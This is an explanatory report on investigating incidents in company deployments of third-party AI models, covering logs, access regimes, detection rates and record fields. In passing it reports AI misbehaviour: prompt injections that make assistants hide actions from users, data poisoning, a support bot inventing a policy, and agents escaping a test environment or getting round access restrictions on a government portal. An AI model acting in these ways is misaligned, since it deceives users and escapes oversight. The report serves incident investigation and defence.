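# Investigating incidents in company deployments of third-party AI models: logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and orchestration settings

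## What a company can and cannot see when it runs someone else's model

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has misbehaved or done harm, such as when a chatbot misleads a customer or a software agent makes a payment that nobody wanted. (The term can also mean using AI in ordinary digital forensics, such as to sort seized files.) The investigator tries to reconstruct what the system did and why, well enough that the findings hold up if a regulator, a court or the other party to a contract challenges them. This requires a chain of custody, a record of who collected, held and changed each piece of evidence, and when.

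Many companies that investigate these incidents did not make the model involved. A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model, and it keeps the weights and the records on its own servers. The deployer is the company that builds and runs an application on a model it did not train. The deployer writes the instructions, supplies the documents and connects the payment system, but it usually cannot see the weights or the training text.

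Suppose an insurer runs a support assistant on its website using another company's model. The assistant handles 20,000 messages a day, draws on 40,000 stored passages from policies and help pages, and can approve goodwill payments. A customer asks how long she has to file a claim. The assistant tells her 90 days, although her policy allows only 30, and pays her €200. Investigators would have to work out from the system's records of her message where the 90-day figure came from and what allowed the payment.

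### One message, step by step

The message arrives at the insurer's application, which runs on servers the insurer owns or rents. The application can store the text, the time and the customer's account. If it also gives the request an identifier and passes that identifier to every later step, the insurer can link the records of all the steps taken for that request into a trace. Without the identifier, someone has to match records by their timestamps, with a new message arriving about every four seconds.

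The application then reads its orchestration configuration, the settings that determine which model, tools, permissions, filters and approval steps a request passes through. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes requests on to many different models. Teams that sent between 100,000 and 1 million requests a month regularly used eight models on average. The invented insurer's traffic is about 600,000 messages a month, so an investigator there shouldn't assume that one model answered everything. The configuration belongs to the deployer, and so does its change history, if anyone kept one.

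The same goes for the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions that the application sends to the model with every request. The insurer might use it to tell the model to answer only from company documents and to stay polite.

Those documents sit in the retrieval store, a searchable collection from which the application adds passages to a request. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software has split each document into passages called chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the customer asks about her deadline, the application turns her question into numbers in the same way, finds the closest matches among the 40,000 chunks, and copies a handful of them into the request. It can record which chunks it picked, how well each one matched, and what the text was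 at that moment, which matters because staff keep adding and replacing documents. To see the whole store as it stood that day, the insurer needs a snapshot, or dated copy. An outdated help page could produce a wrong deadline by accident. In retrieval poisoning, someone deliberately places false or manipulative text in the store to shape answers.

The application then assembles the context window, which is the full text the model receives for one call: system prompt, conversation, retrieved texts and tool results. (Engineers also use the term for the maximum length of that text.) Nothing else about this customer reaches the model. So the 90 days either appeared in that text or came from the model itself, through its training or a bad guess. A deployer that has kept the context window can at least check the text. Instructions, documents and customer messages all reach the model as one stream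 of tokens, so the model can follow a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction. Any text in the input that the model follows this way, against the deployer's intention, is called prompt injection.

The insurer's own code assembles this text, so the insurer can save it, though it may not. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a context window usually disappears with the request unless someone has set up the system to keep it.

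The application then sends the context window to the provider's API (application programming interface, the agreed format in which one program calls another). The provider may choose between several versions of the model, run its own safety filters and add its own instructions. While the model runs, the provider's chips hold intermediate results, including the key-value cache, which works as a memory of the text so far. New requests soon overwrite these results, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun, of the University of Guelph and Aalborg University, call recovering them largely aspirational with present tools. The provider can keep its own record of the request, including the model version and the route the request took, but the deployer doesn't see that record.

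The provider returns the output, the number of tokens and, typically, a model name and a request number. The deployer can write all this into its serving log, which records the time, caller, model version, settings, input, output and token counts for each call to the model. The deployer copies the model version from the provider's response and cannot verify it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, which is verifiable, dated proof of which model version and settings produced a given output.

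The output then passes through the deployer's own filters, which may block or change it. A thorough log includes both the unfiltered output and the text the customer saw.

Sometimes the output contains no answer for the customer, only a tool call, which is the model's request that software perform an action, such as a search or a payment. For the €200, the tool call would be a few structured lines giving the name of the payment function, the amount and the customer's number. The insurer's software then reads those lines, checks them against whatever permissions the configuration contains, and instructs the payment system. It adds the result to the context window and calls the model again to get a reply for the customer. One message can therefore lead to two or more calls, each with a different context window and its own line in the serving log. The deployer can hold the tool call, the outcome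 of the permission check and the entry in the payment ledger. The ledger entry would probably exist even if the insurer had logged nothing about the AI, because it is needed for accounting.

### Three degrees of access

The insurer can keep records of every step on its own side of the API, but of almost nothing on the model provider's side. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their account of AI forensics on this kind of boundary. They argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access, and only then on the type of AI system, and they distinguish three regimes of access.

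White-box access means having the model's weights, training configuration, training and fine-tuning data, and training pipeline. The investigator with this access is usually the model's owner. Grey-box access means having everything around the model (logs, prompts, retrieved texts, tool records, settings) but not its weights or training data. A company that deploys a third party's model is the standard example. Black-box access means having only the inputs, outputs and behaviour that anyone could observe from outside. Regulators often start with this level of access.

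In one hypothetical incident, a financial advisory firm runs an assistant on a third party's model, and over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match up its logs, prompts and tool records. It can also attempt a replay, which means sending a rebuilt request to the model, usually many times, to see how often the behaviour returns. It finds that a suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the steering by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The provider, which has the weights and fine-tuning data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs. The three parties can support their conclusions about the same incident with different degrees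 of confidence.

The regimes depend on what an investigator actually has, whatever the investigator's job title, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn against reading them as tidy boxes. Real access is often fragmented: someone has the weights but not the training data, or logs but no system prompts, or API transcripts without the retrieval store. This caveat matters more for deployers than it might seem. An insurer that never switched on logging is a grey-box investigator on paper. In practice it may have a customer's screenshot and a ledger entry, which puts it roughly where the regulator is, looking at its own product from outside. (The scheme comes from a position paper, and its creators say that nobody has yet evaluated the workflow they derive from it across a body of real investigations. It is useful for sorting out who can see what, and that is all it has to do here.)

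Companies use language models under several kinds of arrangement, and four common ones land in different places on the scale.

| Arrangement | What the company can hold | What stays with others | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model called by API | System prompt, context windows, retrieval store, settings, tool records, serving log | Weights, training data, the provider's server records | Grey-box |
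| Packaged assistant bought as software | Conversations, its own uploaded documents, any logs the vendor lets it export | System prompt, assembled context, most settings, weights, training data | Between grey-box and black-box |
| Model fine-tuned through the provider | Everything in the API case, plus the fine-tuning examples | Weights before and after tuning, original training data | Grey-box, with one piece of white-box |
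| Open weights run in house | Weights, memory, all logs and settings | Original training data and pipeline | White-box, minus the model's history |

When a company uses a packaged assistant, there can be two other companies between it and the model's weights. The software vendor has often built its product on a provider's API, so the vendor is also a grey-box investigator. The client has to ask the vendor for what it cannot see, and the vendor may have to ask the provider.

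Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own examples through a provider knows exactly which ones it sent. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model on old support conversations, it could quickly search them for "90 days". A match would only suggest that those conversations caused the answer, because showing that they did requires tests on the model's weights, which the provider holds.

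A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own servers keeps the model file, so it can investigate an incident using the same model that was running at the time, even a year later. But developers seldom release the training data with the weights, so the company may not be able to find out whether the model learned a behavior from a poisoned document. A company can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting firm, an arrangement the table omits. The host then holds the server records, and the company has to trust that the host serves the published weights unaltered.

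### Is grey-box access really the most common?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the grey-box posture is the most common one in practice and the one in which incidents today are most often first discovered, but they give no figures for either claim.

The question affects many firms. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. In the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used some AI, most often language models that generate text. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, reports that only 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used language models in June 2026. The two surveys differ in their samples and questions, and neither figure shows who hosts the models.

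The closest figures on how many companies run someone else's model come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology based on 3,500 telephone interviews with private firms in early 2025. Among the 598 firms that used language AI, 71% had bought external software or ready-to-use systems, 9% had outsourced the development, and 14% had developed something in house. That 14% includes firms that adapted existing software, so the share that trained their own model must be a good deal smaller. The split was similar for agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), at 65%, 10% and 12%, though only 59 firms answered.

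So very few British firms can be in a white-box position with their language models, but the others are not necessarily in a grey-box one. "Ready-to-use" is a broad category, and when DSIT's interviewers asked about language tools, people mostly recognised and used tools like ChatGPT and Copilot. A firm whose staff type questions into ChatGPT has the conversations and not much else. More firms could well use packaged assistants than applications with their own system prompt and retrieval store, in which case the most common position would be closer to black-box than Dehghantanha and Homayoun suppose. Their claim seems safer if limited to firms that build applications.

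Insurers fit it better. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), and nearly two-thirds already used generative AI. According to EIOPA, they rely heavily on third parties, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), gives 38% of respondents as using RAG, 21% as using fine-tuning, and 27% as using models as supplied, with neither. Even insurers that "make" rather than "buy" mostly build their own application on a third-party or open-source model. An insurer with RAG typically has a document collection that it can inspect, so some grey-box access must be common in the industry, although fewer than half of respondents used RAG and most applications were still proofs of concept. The invented insurer is further along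 than nearly all of these, since only 49 of the 957 uses that respondents described were customer-facing agentic systems.

The claim would be hard to defend for AI in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that third parties supplied only a third of all AI use cases in the sector. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of use cases, so the figure mostly describes other kinds of machine learning, which firms more often build themselves. In the British survey, 24% of firms that used machine learning had developed it in house, compared with 14% for language AI, and 55% had bought it. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) gives a similar figure for 2021, when 53% of EU firms using AI had bought ready-to-use systems. Buying seems to have become more common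 with language models, though this comparison relies on surveys of different countries.

The sudden rise of open-weight models might seem to overturn all this. In 2025, closed models still processed nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, according to an MIT Sloan report on a paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. By June 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter traffic that could be classified as open or closed, according to the venture investor Tunguz. On Vercel's gateway, their share of tokens rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August.

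These large shifts are in which models firms rent. OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway both pass requests on to model services, so a firm that runs a model entirely on its own machines would not normally show up in their numbers. Constellation Research hypothesizes that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they take on the work of hosting them. Token totals are also a poor measure of how many firms are involved, because a few heavy users can change them a lot. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had such a model in production.

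### How companies end up there

Companies mostly use someone else's model because they can't build their own. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," the owner or manager of a very small retail firm told DSIT's interviewers. Others mentioned money: custom software has a large upfront cost, whereas a firm can drop a ready-made product that disappoints. DLA Piper reports that large insurers also face a significant shortage of skilled staff, and that they respond by buying standard products for general office work. For core business, where they hope to beat competitors, they write the application themselves and rent or download the model, which gives them more control over the application and its data. This second approach also gives investigators a good deal of evidence, though I doubt that many firms choose it for that reason.

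The provider has reasons to withhold what the company cannot see. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article by lawyers on such incidents, notes that model weights may qualify as trade secrets. Training data and server records can contain other people's personal information. Even a provider that wanted to help would have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence to an outside investigator, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out.

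A contract could settle some of this in advance, but often it doesn't. The Legal 500 cautions that an AI vendor's contract may not say whether the vendor must cooperate in a forensic investigation, and advises companies to check before they need that cooperation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in finance, gives European insurers some leverage, and respondents to the insurance survey mentioned it as a way to manage their dependence on suppliers.

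Without that, a deployer still has its own logs. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) recommends that insurers log their prompts, because a firm that can't inspect the model can still compare its inputs with its outputs. This is good advice, but the comparison has limits. It could show the invented insurer that no retrieved passage mentioned 90 days, but not why the model produced the number anyway.

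The insurer in the invented case wrote its own application and calls the provider's model through an API, so it nominally has grey-box access. Its contract with the provider covers price, uptime and data protection, but gives it no right to see the provider's records of individual requests.

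## How incidents first come to light

In the invented case, the insurer's customer asked about the claim deadline 20 days after a pipe burst in her kitchen and read in the assistant's answer that she had 90 days. She sent in her claim on day 32, and the claims department rejected it as two days late. Nobody at the insurer knew anything had gone wrong until she complained, 12 days after the assistant answered her. The application had handled an ordinary request and an ordinary payment, and no alarm had gone off.

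### A wrong answer counts as a success

When one program calls another over the web, the reply carries a status number, such as 200 for a successful request or 500 for a server failure. Ordinary monitoring software counts these numbers, measures response times and traffic, and alerts an engineer when any of these measurements crosses a threshold. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, reproduce one such monitor from Microsoft, which raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour.

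The reply that wrongly says 90 days returns an HTTP 200 status, takes the usual time and costs about as much as a correct one. To detect the mistake, a program would have to check the reply against what the policy allows. Even a monitor that could do this would miss a handful of wrong answers a day if its alarm were set at 4%. The insurer gets about 830 messages an hour, so about 33 answers would have to be wrong in the same hour to trigger it.

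Sometimes the model turns an error message into prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system that writes digests from stored notes. A malformed character broke one request, and a logging function wrote the server's error message into the channel meant for data. The next step saved the message as if it came from the notes. The model, which had been prompted to look for patterns, then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system sent this to its user as a routine digest while every test passed. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

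### What Microsoft's tickets show

The largest study of who first notices incidents comes from a provider, Microsoft. Chen and colleagues took resolved incidents dated June 2020 to February 2024 from the company's ticket database. They selected those from generative-AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which companies rent OpenAI's models, and added tickets whose titles contained words like "GPT" or "LLM". This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, which they compared with an equal number from other cloud services.

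| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

"People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the 38.3% doesn't measure customer complaints alone. The second row measures the variety of monitors. For every 100 incidents that monitors caught, there were about 26 different monitors in the generative-AI services and 74 in other services, so a few kinds of monitor caught most of the incidents in the generative-AI services. Those monitors were also less reliable than people, whereas monitors in other services were slightly more reliable than people.

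Bad output that no monitor can judge is probably only part of the reason people reported more incidents. In a smaller sample of high-severity incidents, Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% as invalid inference, meaning that the call succeeded but the output was bad. Most of these were poor or irrelevant responses, and the rest were content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Users often reported them. But even if people had reported every one, they would account for less than half of the 38.3% of incidents that people reported, though the comparison is rough because the two samples differ. Chen and colleagues point to immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service.

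A deployer can't assume that these percentages apply to its own incidents. They come from one provider, whose data end in February 2024, several generations of models ago, and they leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Most importantly, Microsoft opens a ticket when something is wrong with its own service. In the insurer's case the service may have worked correctly, so a wrong deadline in one customer's chat would most likely not be in the database.

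A later Microsoft study found a higher rate of automatic detection, but for a narrower kind of failure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs models for customers. Monitors detected about 74% of them. Nearly all 156 produced an error code, which makes a failure easier to detect automatically, and in 115 cases the code was 500, which indicates a server failure.

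### Evidence from deployers

There seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026, across many deploying companies, of who first noticed that an application had misled or harmed someone. The *Agent Incident Registry*, a public collection from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, records how each reported incident came to light. However, it contains only incidents that somebody made public, and the company says it gives no base rates for deployments.

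Wu's is the closest thing to a deployer's breakdown of how incidents are discovered, but it covers only one system with one user. Wu's assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on models from eight providers, with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between April and June 2026, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which something failed while every indicator stayed green. A person reading the output noticed roughly 70% of them, through observations such as "this digest looks shallow". The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

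As Wu concedes, the tests' near-zero score means little, because a failure that a test caught would not have qualified for the list. The 70% is more informative, but it is an estimate by the system's owner, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant and no independent check. The owner also reads most of what the system produces and knows what it should look like, whereas the insurer's assistant answers 20,000 messages a day from people who mostly don't know the right answer.

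### Complaints

The best-documented recent case of a customer complaint exposing a wrong answer involved Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, users were logged out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" that, according to eWeek, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and that the policy did not exist. The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and other customers said they were cancelling. A company representative replied on Reddit (three hours later, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua) that there was no such policy. Cofounder Michael Truell later apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

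Those customers believed the chatbot's answer and were angry about the policy, so they weren't reporting a chatbot error. Anyone at Anysphere who knew the product could see at once that the bot had invented the policy, but outsiders had no way to tell. The answer also made a real bug look like intended behavior, which is likely to discourage people from reporting it.

A company that searches its complaints for the word "chatbot" can miss relevant ones. The insurer's customer, for example, files her complaint as a dispute over a late claim, so it goes to the claims department. Microsoft's tickets show a milder version of the same problem. Engineers had to transfer 14.3% of human-reported generative-AI incidents to another team, compared with 9.3% of monitor-reported ones, partly because automatic reports name the failing service in their titles. A complaint form could provide some of that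 advantage by asking where the customer read the information.

Complaints reveal errors that harm customers and that customers eventually discover. They miss the customer who was told the deadline was 90 days, filed on day 10 anyway and never learned that the answer was wrong, and the one who was told she had no cover and gave up. People also seldom complain about receiving money. The insurer's customer doesn't mention the €200, and someone finds it only by looking through her account.

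### Staff, refunds and bills

Staff who deal with the consequences of an incident are often better placed to notice it than staff who read transcripts. A claims handler who sees three late claims in a week, each with a note that the website promised 90 days, has found a pattern without looking at the assistant. Others will hear about it only if the handler knows whom to tell.

Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the system's output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that this kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. The method scales badly to large volumes of output. If 10 of the insurer's 20,000 daily answers are bad, a reviewer who reads 100 random answers a day will come across a bad one about every 20 working days, and will recognise it only if they know the policy in question. Reading is much more productive when the answers are selected by a sign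 of trouble, such as a customer asking the same question twice.

Business figures reveal errors that add up to a large amount. If the assistant started approving goodwill payments for everyone who mentioned a burst pipe, the finance department would see it in the daily total, but it could easily miss a single wrong payment. Suppose the assistant makes 150 goodwill payments a day, averaging €40, for a total of €6,000. One mistaken payment of €200 would raise the total by about 3%, which is probably less than its usual daily variation. A rule that lists individual payments above €150 would catch that payment the same day, but would miss the same amount paid in five payments of €40.

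The bill from the model provider can also reveal an incident. Software agents can get stuck in a loop and call the same tool repeatedly. Attackers can also send inputs designed to run up costs, which security researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends token budgets, limits on tool calls and automatic checks for unusual bills. These measures can stop a loop within minutes if they run continuously, but a company that waits for the invoice can only stop it at the end of the month. They don't catch wrong answers that are short and add little to the bill.

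### Security alerts, and attacks that the user can't see

A company's security team usually watches for signs of intruders, such as strange logins, malicious files and data leaving for odd destinations. This monitoring can catch AI agents quickly when they behave like intruders. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

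An assistant that pays a customer €200 is using a payment function that its owner gave it. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, told a 2026 security conference that many significant AI risks lie outside what security teams can observe. "There may be no attacker here," he said. The newsletter mrdecentralize (2026) reports that the security company Cyera examined public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases of damage by agents in businesses, 188 of which (55%) involved no outside attacker. Public reports are a skewed sample and Cyera sells security products, so 55% is a poor estimate of the true rate, but the count makes it hard to argue that cases without an outside attacker are rare exceptions.

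When there is an attacker, the user may be the last to know, because instructions planted in a document or an email can make the model take an action and leave it out of the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition on such concealed prompt injections. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An instruction planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user misses the deadline without seeing any sign of a problem.

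The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Automatic checks confirmed the harmful action in nearly all the scenarios, and another judge scored whether the reply hid the action in 34 of them. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound rather than a real-world frequency, because participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which tool call to aim for. An outsider attacking the insurer would normally have neither advantage.

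Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that after a successful prompt injection, the final reply sometimes mentions the injected action and sometimes describes only what the user had asked for. A deployer that relies on user reports will therefore hear about only some injections and misjudge how many there are. If the insurer kept its tool records, it could check them for actions that no customer requested, though it would have to find the planted text separately.

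### Word from outside

Outside researchers mostly report weaknesses, often before anyone has exploited them, so the deployer still has to find out whether an incident occurred. The report may also go to someone other than the deployer. Dziemian and colleagues shared each AI laboratory's data with that laboratory and the full set with British and American government institutes. Companies that build applications on those models were not among the listed recipients, although they can request an evaluation against the full benchmark.

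The model provider is well placed to notice a fault that affects many customers at once. Chen and colleagues mention faulty chips that made a model produce gibberish, which a provider can trace to particular machines. But the provider has no way of knowing that a household policy allows 30 days rather than 90.

Sometimes the first report comes from whoever the system harmed. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents, which had got out of a test environment. In a second case, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines found a way around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to June 18, but nobody notified the government agency Services Australia until September 10, 84 days later.

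The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in July and August are poor guides to what happens at an insurer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed the disclosures and concluded that they weren't evidence about ordinary production deployment. Hugging Face and AISI also have unusually capable security staff. As in those incidents, though, the company that notices the damage may not be the one running the agent, and one of them has to work out whom to call.

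There is no agreed procedure for reporting incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an attempt to create one. In August, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would have to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records of them.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a ledger kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems. The ledger lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

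Half of the disclosures came at least 70 days after the event, according to a vendor's count of incidents that became public, many of them security breaches. Those 70 days include the time companies spent investigating, repairing the damage and talking to lawyers, as well as the time they took to notice the incident. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, a deployer or injured third party who learns of an incident from a disclosure this late will find that the logs from the event are gone.

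### Why not have a program read every answer?

A second model could check each of the assistant's answers against the policy documents. The difficulty is that bad answers are rare. Take the 20,000 answers a day again, with 10 of them bad, and a detector that catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

- True alarms: 90% of 10, or 9 a day.
- False alarms: 1% of 19,990, or about 200 a day.

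Only 9 in 209 alarms are real, about 4%. If checking an alarm takes three minutes, the insurer needs more than ten hours of staff time a day to find nine bad answers. Reviewers will also learn to expect false alarms and pay less attention when a real one arrives.

A detector that caught every bad answer would add one true alarm a day and leave the 200 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one good answer in 2,200. (The 11.0% in the Microsoft study is a different quantity. It is the share of alarms that were false, which in this example is about 96%.)

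The insurer can do better by checking fewer answers. Suppose that 4 of the 10 bad answers are among the 150 that come with a payment. The same detector, run only on those 150, would raise about five alarms a day, three or four of them real. It would not check the other six bad answers. That may be acceptable if they cost less, though a wrong deadline can cost a customer far more than €200. For a larger set of alarms, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends ranking by severity, so that staff at least start with the worst.

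The 90% figure is optimistic for new kinds of error. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to build an automatic reader for the same assistant system. Five fixed rules checked for signs of past failures, such as error codes in the middle of a digest. If a rule fired, a language model examined the text, and the program discarded any problem it reported without quoting the evidence word for word. The rules caught all six test cases based on known failures and raised no false alarms on four clean cases, but they missed all four failures of a kind they hadn't been built to catch.

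Wu labelled 24 past incidents, 16 of which had left nothing in the output for a human or automatic reader to notice. A job that never runs, for example, produces no text. The automatic reader raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, but Wu does not count this as a success because there may have been nothing to find. During development, the reader itself failed silently ten times.

These numbers are small and come from one system, but the pattern is believable. Once the insurer knows about the 90-day answer, it can write a rule that flags every future reply containing a claims deadline other than the one in the customer's policy. The rule would be accurate and inexpensive to run, and the insurer could have written it just as easily a month earlier, but nobody thought of it until the complaint arrived.

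### What to ask the complainant for

The first person to answer a complaint may be a claims handler who doesn't know what a serving log is. A short standard list of what to collect helps the handler save evidence before the customer closes the chat window, clears her browser or changes phones.

- **When it happened,** as exactly as she can say, with the time zone if she was travelling.
- **Where she was chatting:** website, app or email, and whether she had logged in.
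- **Any conversation or reference number,** and any transcript the system emailed to her.
- **Screenshots of the whole conversation,** including her own messages, sent as original files. A retyped version loses the wording, and some messaging apps strip the date from an image.
- **What she gave the assistant** besides her question, such as an uploaded letter or pasted text.
- **Whether she asked more than once,** and whether the answers differed.
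- **Whether her browser was translating the page.** If it was, she may have read words that the assistant never wrote.
- **What she did next because of the answer,** with dates and any letters.
- **Whether she received or lost any money,** even if she isn't complaining about it.
- **Whom else she has told,** including any public post, since other customers may have replied with the same experience.

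It is better not to ask the user to repeat her question about the deadline. The new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the first, and a second conversation on the same subject in the same account makes the records harder to sort out.

The customer may misremember, and anyone can edit a screenshot, so her report helps the insurer find its own records but can't replace them. The time matters most because it narrows the search. If traffic is even through the day, knowing the time to within 20 minutes cuts the search from 20,000 messages to about 280. In the invented case, the customer sends a screenshot that shows the question, the 90 days and her phone's clock at 14:07. She has no reference number because the chat window doesn't display one. The payment ledger shows €200 going to her account in the same minute, when the assistant handled about 14 messages.

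## Deciding what to record before anything goes wrong

The insurer in the invented case still has to find the customer's message among about 14. If its serving log includes customers' account numbers, an engineer can find the message in seconds. Otherwise, someone has to read them all, which is possible only if the log contains the text. How the search can be done depends on what the insurer's engineers chose, months earlier, to record for each call.

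### A minimum record for one call

The sampling settings in the table control how randomly the model picks each token. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. A hash, also in the table, is a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one.

| Field | What to write down | Question it answers later |
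|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier and time | One identifier that the application passes to every step, with times in UTC | Which records belong to this message? |
| User and agent identity | The customer's account, the application or agent, and the credential it used | Who asked, and with whose permissions did the software act? |
| Model version | The name requested, the name returned and the provider's request number | Which model answered, and which record should the provider look for? |
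| Sampling settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, maximum length, and seed if there was one | How much could the answer vary by chance? |
| System prompt version | Version number and hash | Which instructions applied that day? |
| Full input and output | The exact text sent and received, and the text the customer saw | What did the model read and write? |
| Retrieved chunks | Identifier, hash, match score and the search text | Which passages reached the model, and has anyone edited them since? |
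| Tool calls and results | Tool name, arguments, permission check, any human approval, and result | What did the system do, and what allowed it? |
| Filter decisions | Each filter's version and outcome | Did a filter miss, block or change something? |
| Token counts | Input, output and cached tokens | Is the saved text complete? |

The full input is the most valuable of these fields. An engineer can try to rebuild it from the others, but only if the code that assembled it hasn't changed. Token counts provide a simple check that the saved input is complete. If the provider charged for 6,500 input tokens and the saved text comes to 4,000, something is missing.

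TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* has a similar list for heads of security and adds "model reasoning", meaning how the model made its decision. A deployer can record the documents and rules that went into a decision. It can also save any explanation the model writes, but that explanation is itself model output and may not describe what happened inside the model.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, adds fields that are easy to forget, including where the output ended up (a web page, an email template, a database query) and how much data a tool returned. It also advises companies to log changes to permissions, plugins, models and safety rules. These changes happen between calls, so a log of calls alone won't include them. If someone raised the limit on goodwill payments on Tuesday, the record of Wednesday's €200 payment would show only that the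 permission check passed.

### Where to record it

A company can collect these fields in its own application or in a gateway that forwards all its model calls. If it rents the model through a cloud platform, the platform may also offer a log. The provider keeps its own records regardless.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The whole trace, including the customer's account, chunk identifiers, tool results and the text on screen | Calls from other programs, and any step its programmers forgot |
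| Gateway | Requests and answers from every application that uses it, in one format | Chunk identifiers, steps inside the application, and calls that go around it |
| Cloud platform | Calls that reach the model service, including some made with stolen credentials | The customer's identity, unless the application sends it, and what happened after the answer |
| Provider | The route a request took, the model that served it and the provider's own filters | Almost everything on the deployer's side, and the deployer usually can't read it |

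For an assistant like the insurer's, the application's log has to be the main source, because no other log connects the customer, the chunk, the answer and the payment. A second log elsewhere is useful as a check. If the application recorded 20,000 calls on Monday and the platform recorded 20,600, then some program made 600 calls that the application didn't record. The second log doesn't need to include the text, which would give the company a second collection of sensitive conversations to protect.

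### What the cloud platforms record by default

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several companies through its Bedrock service. Invocation logging, which captures requests and answers, is off until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Another AWS log, CloudTrail, records that a call took place, but an investigator who has only CloudTrail can't find out what anybody asked or what the model answered, according to AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads*.

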